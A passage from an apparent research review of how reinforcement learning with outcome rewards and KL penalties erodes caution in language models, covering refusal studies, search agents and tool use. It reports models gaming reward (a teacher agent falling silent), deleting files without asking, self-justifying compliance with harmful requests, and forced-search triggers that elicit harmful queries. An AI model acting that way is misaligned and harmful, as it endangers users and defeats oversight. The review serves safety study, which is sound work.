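A penalty in the second direction would preserve more caution. With β = 0.1, the best policy would still ask in about 1.9 percent of attempts, roughly a thousand times as often as under the usual penalty. That is only a tenth of the original rate, and the reversed penalty would preserve wrong deletions in the same proportion because, like the usual penalty, it applies equally to useful questions and mistakes.

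Research on forgetting mixes the two directions of KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(π_ref‖π) to predict forgetting, but their theorem about the nearest successful policy concerns KL(π‖π_ref). Chen and colleagues also measure the first and penalize the second. The difference often matters little. In the miniature network, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² of 0.96 and 0.93. But they diverge when a behavior disappears. A policy that always succeeds can be the nearest one under KL(π‖π_ref) and infinitely far away under KL(π_ref‖π), because it assigns zero probability to failures that the starting model sometimes produced.

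### When safety and success are unrelated

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make the most direct theoretical argument that outcome rewards can leave safety intact. They begin with the same optimum under a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref). For a given prompt, they assume that each path the model's response can take has a fixed chance of succeeding and a fixed chance of being safe. Let w be exp(success/β), the factor by which the optimum favors a path before the division by Z. They prove that the change in the average safety of responses is no larger than:

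|covariance of safety and w| ÷ average of w

The starting model's probabilities determine the covariance and the average. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they are independent. Cho and colleagues state the result as an upper bound, but each step of their proof is an equality, so the formula gives the exact size of the change.

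If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed verifiable reward can meet this condition, for instance by giving no reward outside the target task. The assumption is plausible for a mathematics problem, where a wrong solution is usually as harmless as a right one. It also fits their experiments, in which training on mathematics and code did not raise the average rate of harmful responses.

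The backup task violates the assumption. If asking a question counts as safe and deleting without asking counts as unsafe, safety and success never occur together, because asking never earns the reward. Their covariance is therefore as negative as their frequencies allow. With s = 0.5, c = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a fall in safety from 0.2 to about 0.00002. The theorem still holds, but its bound allows almost all caution to be lost.

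For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues have a second bound, which limits the change in safety to the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This divergence is the average, over the starting model's responses, of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. They present the bound as a guarantee that holds even in unfavorable cases.

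For a 0/1 reward, the χ² divergence of the best policy approaches (1 − s)/s as β becomes small. At s = 0.5, this limit and its square root are both 1, so the bound allows the rate of safe responses to change by up to 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. At the same s with β = 1, the bound allows a change of 46 points, although asking falls by only 9. A starting model that succeeds more often gets a tighter bound, but it also has less room for caution. At s = 0.9 and small β, the bound is 33 points, but caution can make up at most 10 percent of the starting model's attempts, so the bound still allows it to disappear entirely.

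The penalties used in practice are small enough for these limits to matter. Cho and colleagues list a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. At such values, the penalized optimum is almost the same as the nearest policy that always succeeds. If their models stayed safe, it is more likely because the mathematics reward did little to encourage unsafe behavior, or because training ended early, than because of the penalty.

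### Two earlier warnings

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises more general doubts about relying on a KL penalty. It considers a starting model that imitates people the developer trusts. The penalty keeps the agent close to this model, which may differ from those people in ways that matter.

Suppose a careful administrator never deletes a folder without asking, but a model trained to imitate the administrator does so 1 percent of the time. The usual measure of imitation, the KL divergence from the administrator to the model, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, but because it sometimes deletes folders without asking, the KL divergence from the agent to the administrator is infinite. Reinforcement learning can then make these deletions more common if they increase reward.

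Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid in unfamiliar situations. A good imitator that has never seen a person handle some event should assign some probability to many possible reactions, especially simple ones. They prove that, once an unprecedented event occurs, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the event and the reward. More training data helps very slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run, so experiments are needed to show how relevant it is to language models.

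In their experiment, an agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking with a student. It earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed allowance of KL divergence for the whole conversation. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the allowance, but continuing the pattern used little more. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the original teacher's behavior better in 89 percent of comparisons. Eliminating questions in the backup task takes 0.22 nats, about a hundredth of that allowance.

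Cohen and colleagues point out that the KL penalty provides one firm guarantee. If an outcome has zero probability under the starting model, it also has zero probability under any policy with a finite KL(π‖π_ref). The penalty can therefore block reckless actions that the starting model would never take. It can't block unapproved deletions in the backup task, because the starting model already deletes files without asking now and then.

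Cohen and colleagues propose tying the agent to a more pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when plausible models of the trusted person disagree. Nobody yet has a practical way to build one. They note that even with such an imitator, giving an interrupted attempt a value of 0 would encourage the agent to act whenever its constraint allows, which is the same incentive an outcome reward creates.

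The second warning is about errors in the reward itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards learned from human preferences and treats each one as the true value of a response plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value. It only has to produce the responses with extreme errors slightly more often.

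This cannot happen with an outcome reward, which never exceeds 1. The paper's favorable result is more relevant. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimizing under a KL penalty can raise true value without limit when the errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of true value, and that some weaker conditions that seem sufficient are not. In the backup task, the errors depend on what the agent does. The check scores a sensible question 0 even when the user would have valued it highly, so the reward is too low every time the agent asks. The independence condition therefore fails here, as it does for Cho and colleagues' theorem.

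### Penalties in current recipes

Developers may leave out the penalty for reasons unrelated to caution. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, cites memory limits. The penalty requires keeping a copy of the starting model for comparison with the model being trained, and the project's two H100 processors could not hold both. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a related training algorithm, compares three values of β on a mathematics model. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2 percent with no penalty and 76.3 percent with β = 0.001. Without the penalty, though, performance declined when training continued for hundreds of steps.

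Penalizing distance from the initial model is not universal, though *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on agentic reinforcement learning, describes a KL penalty of this kind as typical. Some KL terms serve a different purpose. In *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to navigate software repositories, the term compares the model with its own previous version. This limits how far one update can go, but the reference moves with the model, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The term also uses the opposite direction, KL(previous‖new), which penalizes dropping a behavior suddenly much more than phasing it out.

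### Inputs outside the training set

Even a strong penalty applies only to the prompts in training. In the idealized mathematics, the best policy for each prompt depends only on that prompt's rewards and starting probabilities. The objective therefore neither protects the refusal of a harmful request that never appears in training nor pushes the model to change it. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it more persistent on file-management tasks may also change how it responds to a request for malware.

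Shenfeld and colleagues provide evidence that such side effects are usually small when the model stays close to the starting model on the new task. They acknowledge that they cannot explain how larger shifts on one task disrupt knowledge of others, and that they have not tested the relationship on the largest models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation, which is another reason for care in applying the relationship to refusals.

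The average KL(π‖π_ref) over training prompts can also stay low when the agent's behavior changes completely on a few of them. Suppose 1 percent of the prompts are ambiguous, and the agent goes from asking for clarification on a fifth of its attempts at those prompts to never asking. The average across all prompts rises by as little as 0.002 nats. To detect the loss, a developer would have to test the agent specifically on ambiguous prompts before and after training.

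## Mathematics training and two kinds of refusal

A training set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so any change in how the trained model treats such requests is spillover. In 2025, Cho and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics responded to harmful requests about as safely as before. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that models trained this way nearly stopped responding that they could not answer a question. Both groups rewarded correct final answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, among other models. Neither gave the models tools, so each rollout was a single written response.

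### Harmful requests

Cho and colleagues compared eight models before and after training. Six were trained with reinforcement learning and two with SFT. The researchers trained three of the six reinforcement learning models themselves and took the other three from public projects, including CodeR1, which was trained to write code.

Each model received 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks, which cover hate speech, polarizing topics, physical safety and other harmful questions. The largest benchmark, BeaverTails, supplied 1,000 prompts. One classifier scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another labeled the response as harmful or not. The paired design compares each trained model with its own starting model on the same prompts, so an unusually safe starting model or an easy set of prompts cannot distort the comparison.

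Mean harmfulness changed by −0.019 after reinforcement learning (95 percent confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006) and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

The significance test was only for an increase in harm. Its p-value of 0.971 for reinforcement learning means the data showed no sign of an average increase, which is weaker than showing that nothing changed. The narrow confidence interval rules out a large average change, but the average combines models in which harm rose with models in which it fell, as the BeaverTails results show.

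| Starting model | Training | Harmfulness score, before → after | Harmful responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 1.703 → 1.687 | 26.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), mathematics | 2.901 → 2.859 | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++), mathematics | 2.901 → 2.763 | 62.6% → 38.0% |
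| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code (CodeR1) | 1.448 → 1.195 | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 1.448 → 1.552 | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 1.091 → 1.348 | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 1.091 → 1.767 | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 1.091 → 2.277 | 9.9% → 50.3% |

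The 32B model became clearly more harmful on BeaverTails, where its score rose by nearly five times the standard error of the difference. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, the share of harmful responses fell only in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had responded harmfully to most of the prompts before training and so had little caution to lose. Without those two, the average change across all five benchmarks is a rise of about 2.4 points instead of a fall of 3.2. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more refusals, because confused or irrelevant responses are harmless too.

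Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than SFT. Across all five benchmarks, the 32B model's mean score rose by about 0.19 after reinforcement learning, while the scores of the two SFT models trained from the same starting model rose by about 0.60 and 1.05. However, other groups had trained the SFT models on different data, and those models had also learned far more mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, they scored 60.0 and 53.3 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the starting model. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 16.7 percent, one more problem than the starting model, and its accuracy on the larger MATH500 test rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. A model that has learned so little new mathematics could be expected to keep most of its other behavior.

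The best evidence that a model can learn a lot without becoming more harmful comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 64.6 to 78.2 percent while its BeaverTails score stayed about the same. But Qwen2.5-7B is a base model without the safety training that an assistant receives, so we can learn little from it about whether trained refusals persist.

The safety prompts also ended with "Let's think step by step" and had no system message (the standing instructions that usually come before a user's request). Removing the "step by step" line changed the 32B model's scores, so the results may not apply exactly to a deployed assistant.

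### Questions without an answer

Shi and colleagues built their test from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable in one of five ways: delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one example, a runner's parents donate $10 for the first kilometer of a race and double the donation for each further kilometer. The edited version leaves out the length of the race.

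The model could decline to edit a problem that it could not plausibly make unanswerable. Two of the researchers then reviewed a sample and judged 87 percent of o3-mini's edits correct. The other edited problems still had an answer or had some other flaw. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), because showing that a competition problem has no answer can take substantial mathematical work. The researchers call the collection Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

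The four models trained were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. On an ordinary problem, this reply earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

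After 200 training steps on answerable problems alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a test of 600 unanswerable word problems written by people, fell from 30 to 8 percent. Shi and colleagues tested all four models on UMWP, on SUM problems that people had verified, and on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Every model refused less on all three tests, and 11 of the 12 final rates were below 10 percent. They report that some refusal rates fell by more than 80 percent.

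Some of these models had seldom refused in the first place. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss, because it counts only the boxed phrase. A model that says a number is missing, then assumes a value and boxes the result, is scored as having answered.

Training reduced refusals through both a direct penalty and spillover. The training problems all had answers, so saying "I don't know" to a hard one earned less reward than an attempt that might succeed. The test problems had no answers, and training included none like them, so the fall in refusals on them is spillover from what the models learned on answerable problems. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the models said "I don't know" during training. If the models rarely said it, the direct penalty seldom applied, and most of the change came from a general push toward giving an answer.

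### Adding unanswerable problems to training

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, where only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often the trained models refused to answer, with and without this change.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary → 10% SUM | SelfAware, ordinary → 10% SUM | SUM test, ordinary → 10% SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
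| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The three larger models ended up refusing far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30 percent of the UMWP problems to refusing 85 percent. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on answerable grade-school problems and from 57 to 50 percent on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points on the competition problems even though it had barely learned to refuse mathematics problems, so refusals probably explain little of its loss. The competition test has only 40 problems, so small differences are unreliable.

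A short calculation shows why the proportion of unanswerable problems matters. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, given everything the model has noticed about it, and q the chance of solving it if it does have an answer. Saying "I don't know" earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)q. Refusing is therefore better when:

q < u ÷ (1 − u)

If a model cannot tell the edited problems from the others, u is their share of the training set. When that share is 1 percent, refusing is the better choice only if the model's chance of solving the problem is below about 1 percent. This threshold rises to 11 percent at a 10 percent share and to 43 percent at a 30 percent share. At a 50 percent share, the model does best by refusing everything.

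Shi and colleagues' experiments with other proportions broadly fit this calculation. Adding 1 percent unanswerable problems had little effect, while adding 50 percent reduced average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama. The 7B and 8B models must have learned to detect many of the flaws, because at 10 percent they refused most unanswerable problems and still solved most grade-school ones. But the same reward encourages a model to give up on a sound problem it is unlikely to solve.

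The transfer to factual questions is harder to interpret. The SelfAware test consisted entirely of unanswerable questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100 percent. The 99 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that the reply carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but not that the model could tell which factual questions have answers.

Later projects have tried to make such refusals more useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Qwen model to decline a question and then ask for or identify the missing information, then trains it on SUM with GRPO. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) trains four reasoning models on a mixture with about 60 percent unanswerable questions and penalizes reasoning that continues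 after the model has worked out whether information is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7 percent on average, reasoning became 44 percent shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer.

### Why one refusal survived better

The most direct explanation for the contrast is that "I don't know" is an alternative to answering on every mathematics problem, while refusing to help with a crime is not. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how training a model toward one reply on some items affects its replies to related items. In one task, a model judged whether programs were correct or buggy. When training favored "buggy" on buggy programs alone, the share of correct programs that the model called correct fell from 80 percent to 0 within 30 steps. On a logic task, they calculated from the model's gradients that, before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of items would move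 the verdicts on both classes by almost the same amount, as if the model had a single general tendency to give one verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov had fine-tuned these models to begin each response with the verdict, which may make the link between classes unusually strong, and they did not test harmful requests.

Another explanation is that harmful requests look very different from the training data. A difference in subject matter alone does not fit the SelfAware results, however. SelfAware questions, such as one about aliens, have little in common with competition problems, yet refusals on them fell when training rewarded only mathematical answers and rose sharply when it rewarded "I don't know" on mathematics. For both the factual and the mathematical questions, an instruction invited the same form of reply. A refusal of a harmful request is usually worded differently and depends on other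 features of the prompt, so mathematics training may affect it less.

A weaker KL penalty is unlikely to explain why Shi and colleagues saw a larger loss of caution than Cho and colleagues. Shi and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for all their models, ten times the value that Cho and colleagues used for their 7B model, though the values are not exactly comparable because the two algorithms apply the penalty differently.

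The two kinds of refusal may also have differed in strength before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to only 14 percent of the BeaverTails prompts, but it admitted ignorance on only 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that safety training can protect a model during later training, because the model rarely produces harmful behavior that could be reinforced. In one environment, two 7B base models learned harmful behavior under GRPO, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or none. The direction of the effect varied by environment.

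The two original studies cannot separate the effect of competition between replies from that of the strength of the earlier habit. They also differ in algorithm, training data and scoring. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on the same problems, with and without the invitation to say "I don't know", and measure both kinds of refusal before and after. If competition is the main cause, the invitation should make "I don't know" replies decline more but have no effect on refusals of harmful requests.

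### Both refusals in one study

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, come closest to that experiment. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and on programming. For each task, they trained one version with SFT and another with GRPO on the same dataset, which removes a major weakness of Cho and colleagues' comparison. They measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusals of harmful requests and of questions about things that do not exist.

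Across 60 comparisons with the starting models, the average change was 1.53 percentage points after reinforcement learning and 4.96 points after SFT. In 47 of the 60, the change after reinforcement learning was demonstrably smaller than 5 points. Ten were too uncertain to classify, and three showed a clear change, all in Llama 3.1 8B. That model became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also attempted more answers on a hallucination test, which greatly shifted its hallucination rate. This pattern resembles the contrast between the two original studies, although the hallucination rate measures errors on questions about real facts, not refusals of unanswerable questions.

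None of the other three models showed a clear change in hallucination, so rewarding correct mathematics or code does not always have this effect. Shi and colleagues' instruction to say "I don't know" may have made the reply common enough for training to penalize it. But the hallucination test had only 250 prompts, and Elcock and colleagues ran each training setup once, so they could have missed a change of a few points.

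Adding a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models reduced the average change in behavior from 4.68 to 2.29 points at the heaviest setting, β = 0.5. In this case the penalty limited spillover to other kinds of prompt, even though it was measured only on mathematics and code. It reversed improvements as well as losses.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each training stage, on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly. Abstention generally improved during SFT and preference training, then declined in the last stage, which rewarded correct mathematics and instruction following. Abstention can also decline without outcome rewards. s1.1 and a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model both learned through SFT on written reasoning, and both abstained less than the models they started from.

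### Disagreement from public models

Comparisons of finished reasoning models are less reassuring about harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful prompts to public models trained to reason about mathematics, code or science. These models gave unsafe answers to between 60 and 95 percent of the prompts, compared with fewer than 5 percent for the models they were trained from. Their reasoning often justified complying, for instance by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card data was a security tester.

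Yong and Bach's list of affected models includes two families trained only by reinforcement learning, which conflicts with Cho and colleagues' conclusion. Part of the disagreement may come from Yong and Bach's stricter standard, which set the threshold for an unsafe answer at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. They also compared models that different developers had trained in different ways, so their results cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

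In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found mixed changes in public models from the GRPO family. These models refused 16.7 percent of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 24.5 percent for the instruction-tuned models, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' findings. But refusals of harmless ethics questions rose from 0.5 to 15.8 percent, so the models had not simply become more willing to answer. Toxicity under ordinary prompts rose from 17.7 to 31.4 percent, and was even higher in SFT models, at 41.9 percent.

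The cause is uncertain because of how these models were trained. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, began reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek's R1, so comparing it with Qwen's instruction-tuned model measures the combined effect of both stages. Kini and colleagues' figures suggest that the imitation stage mattered more. On ordinary toxicity prompts, the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 357 nats for the imitation-trained model and 346 for DeepScaleR.

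In several of these studies, models still detected the problem after they had stopped acting on it. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labeled 95 to 99 percent of the harmful prompts as unsafe when asked to classify them. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models typically identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, a simple classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of item from the model's internal activations after the model had begun giving nearly all of them the same verdict. A developer who tests only whether a trained model can identify a harmful or unanswerable request could therefore miss the loss of caution.

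## Search agents and harmful queries

Unlike a model that only answers mathematics problems, a search agent can do harm through its queries as well as its answers. It can look for harmful material before it answers, or even while it refuses. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, scored refusals, answers and queries separately to find out how search training changes a model's response to harmful requests. They later added larger models and a second training algorithm, and retitled the paper *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*.

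### Training on ordinary questions

The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. All four had already learned through instruction tuning to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model with PPO and with GRPO, using either a local copy of Wikipedia or live web search, for 16 runs in total.

The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of factual questions. Some take several searches. For example, the agent must find the country where a given politician's party operates before it can look up who won that country's 2018 presidential election.

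The reward depends mainly on whether the answer exactly matches the stored one, but it also gives a little credit for searching. A correct answer scores 1 if the response follows a set sequence of reasoning, searching and answering, and 0.8 if it does not. A wrong answer scores 0.1, or 0.2 if the response follows the sequence, or 0.3 if the retrieved passages also contain the right answer. A plain refusal scores 0. The KL penalty in the objective does little to restrain the model because its β is only 0.001.

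For testing, the researchers sampled 299 single-sentence harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on laundering money, from four public benchmarks. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how firmly each response refused, how harmless the answer was and how harmless each query was. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. Two people also rated 100 of the responses. Their ratings correlated well with the judge's but were somewhat lower, so the true scores may be slightly worse than reported.

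### Refusals in normal use

The trained models still had high refusal scores when nobody interfered with their responses. With local search, the 7B Qwen model's average score was 91.8 before training and 92.5 after it, and Llama's was 96.2 and 97.1. With web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1 and Llama's from 98.8 to 97.2. Instruction tuning seems to account for most of this caution. When the researchers gave the same search training to versions of the two models without instruction tuning, the refusal scores with local search were only 38.5 and 31.0.

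Training even preserved Qwen's way of refusing. The original model declined to explain money laundering and offered to describe the legal consequences instead. The trained agent also declined, then searched for those consequences.

The queries were less reassuring. The trained 7B Qwen model scored 72.3 for query safety with local search, and about a fifth of its queries were harmful. For Llama, 52 percent of queries were harmful with local search and 57 percent with web search, although nothing had pushed it to search. But Llama seldom searched after refusing. It wrote only 23 local and 21 web queries across the 299 requests, so each percentage represents about a dozen harmful queries.

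The 14B Qwen model is a more worrying exception, because a developer who read only its replies would have thought it safe. It scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for query safety. Yang and colleagues give no query scores for the starting models in normal use, so it is unclear how much of this behavior training caused.

### When a search comes before the refusal

The researchers then made the models begin their responses with a search, before they could refuse. The 7B Qwen model's query safety fell 69 percent, from 72.3 to 22.7. On the original five-point scale, its average query score fell from 3.9 to 1.9, where a 2 means the search would largely turn up harmful information. With web search, Llama's query safety fell by a similar proportion, from 37.5 to 11.4. Scores for refusal and answer safety fell less, with Qwen's refusal score dropping from 92.5 to 71.8 and its answer safety from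 89.5 to 65.4.

Interrupting the refusal does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers made Qwen open with words of agreement instead of a search, its query safety stayed at 60 or above. When they inserted a short refusal just before the search, the refusal score remained 92.5, but query safety dropped to 46.0.

The first version of the paper reported a larger fall in query safety for the same experiment, up to 82.4 percent, and the abstract of Yang and colleagues in the ICML 2026 conference listing repeats that figure. The percentages differ mainly because the first version divided each fall by the gap between the trained model's score and that of its counterpart without instruction tuning, whereas the current version divides by the trained model's own score. Qwen's fall from 72.3 to 22.7 is 81 percent by the first method and 69 percent by the second.

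Both percentages compare the trained model with itself, so neither measures the effect of training. Isolating that effect requires applying the same trigger to the starting model. The table shows this comparison, along with a third version trained with a safety penalty. The ranges in the middle column cover two forms of the trigger, both with local search.

| Score when a search comes first | Before search training | After search training | After training with the safety penalty |
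|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal | 75.3 | 72–77 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 7B, answer safety | 74.8 | 65–73 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 7B, query safety | 37.0 | 23–29 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3B, refusal | 79.2 | 74–79 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3B, answer safety | 78.1 | 71–73 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3B, query safety | 22.5 | 13–14 | 24.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, the models already wrote harmful queries when forced to search first. Training lowered query safety by a further 8 to 14 points for Qwen and about 9 for Llama, while refusal scores hardly changed. Most of the fall from 72.3 to 22.7 therefore comes from the forced search rather than the training.

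The columns come from separate experiments, so small gaps between them mean little. The difference in query safety is more credible because it recurs across tests and training setups. In tests that forced a search, the trained Qwen model's queries were less safe than the starting model's at each of the first five positions in the response, with both local and web search. Each training setup was run only once, but the same pattern appeared across setups.

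### Why the queries became more harmful

Yang and colleagues trace this spillover to the reward, which is higher for search queries that mirror the user's request. When the request is harmful, an agent that has learned to mirror it searches for the harmful material.

Results from copies of the models saved throughout training fit this account. Over 200 steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while query safety under the trigger fell, with the drop visible by step 50. However, many things change together during training. The researchers did not train a version without the extra reward for searching, so it is hard to separate mirroring from a general tendency to search.

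The researchers also looked for the change inside the models. A language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word it processes. They averaged the activations at the start of harmful queries, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction along which the two kinds of query differ. By training step 200, the models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of this direction as they had before training.

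The direction also affects what the model searches for. With the trigger in place, the original Qwen model wrote 78 safe queries out of 267. When the researchers pushed its activations toward the harmless end, it wrote 158, often by adding a phrase such as "legal consequences of" to the query. A weaker push the other way reduced the number to 67. In Llama, a push toward the harmless end raised the number of safe queries from 57 to 132.

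In Qwen, this direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. Steering along the refusal direction mostly made the model write a refusal as its search query. If query choice and refusal are largely separate inside the model, training can damage query choice while leaving refusal intact, which matches the pattern in the scores.

This separation also limits what closeness to the starting model can guarantee. Like the starting model, the trained model usually begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal, so an average over usual responses would show little change. Much of the change is in what the model does after an early search, and it seldom searches early unless prompted to.

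### A penalty on the query

Yang and colleagues used the same direction to correct the reward. Each time the model in training began a query, a frozen copy of the starting model processed the response up to that point. They measured how far the copy's activations pointed toward the harmful end and subtracted 16 times that amount from the reward. They applied no penalty when the activations were on the harmless side.

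All the training questions were still harmless, but about 10 percent of Qwen's queries and 14 percent of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. A typical projection of 0.04 incurred a penalty of 0.64 points, compared with a maximum reward of 1. By step 50, the share of Qwen's queries that incurred the penalty had fallen below 1 percent.

The penalty returned query safety under the trigger to the starting models' level with little effect on accuracy. That level was already low, as the table shows, so the penalty prevented further damage but did not make the agents safe. The researchers tested the penalty only against the trigger they had used to find the problem, not against attacks designed to get around it.

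The runs with the safety penalty also used a KL penalty ten times as heavy as in the main experiments, but the heavier KL penalty alone probably doesn't explain the recovery in query safety. In a control run, the researchers replaced the harmful direction with a random one. None of the queries fell on the random direction's positive side, so the safety penalty never applied, and query safety did not recover. This comparison assumes that the other settings, including the heavier KL penalty, were the same.

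### Tools without new training

The starting models' poor scores under the trigger suggest another explanation for unsafe search agents. Giving a model tools may weaken its refusals even if it isn't trained to use them. Several groups have tested this by changing only the model's situation, not its weights.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, a 3B Qwen model refused 96 percent without retrieval, 68 percent with Wikipedia and 55 percent with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96 percent to between 85 and 89 percent. In a follow-up with a Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in refusals. Retrieving more documents added little, and more accurate retrieval did not restore refusals. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found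 that even pages containing warnings raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 25 percent over no retrieval.

Merely showing a model a tool can have a similar effect. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests under increasingly agent-like conditions. A system prompt that described the model as an agent made little difference. Showing the model a relevant tool lowered refusals in all eight, even when they were instructed to reply in ordinary conversation. An explicit instruction to call the tool lowered refusals further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of requests in conversation, about 40 to 55 percent when shown tools, and 10 percent when instructed to call them. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell only from 94 to 78 percent.

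Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested two of the starting models that Yang and colleagues used. Each request came with a relevant web page's URL. Without any search training, Qwen2.5 7B called the retrieval tool on 70 percent of harmful requests and Llama 3.2 3B on 64 percent. Across seven models, the models also wrote a refusal in about a third of their calls for harmful requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports the same mismatch in other tool tasks, where models went ahead with up to 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat.

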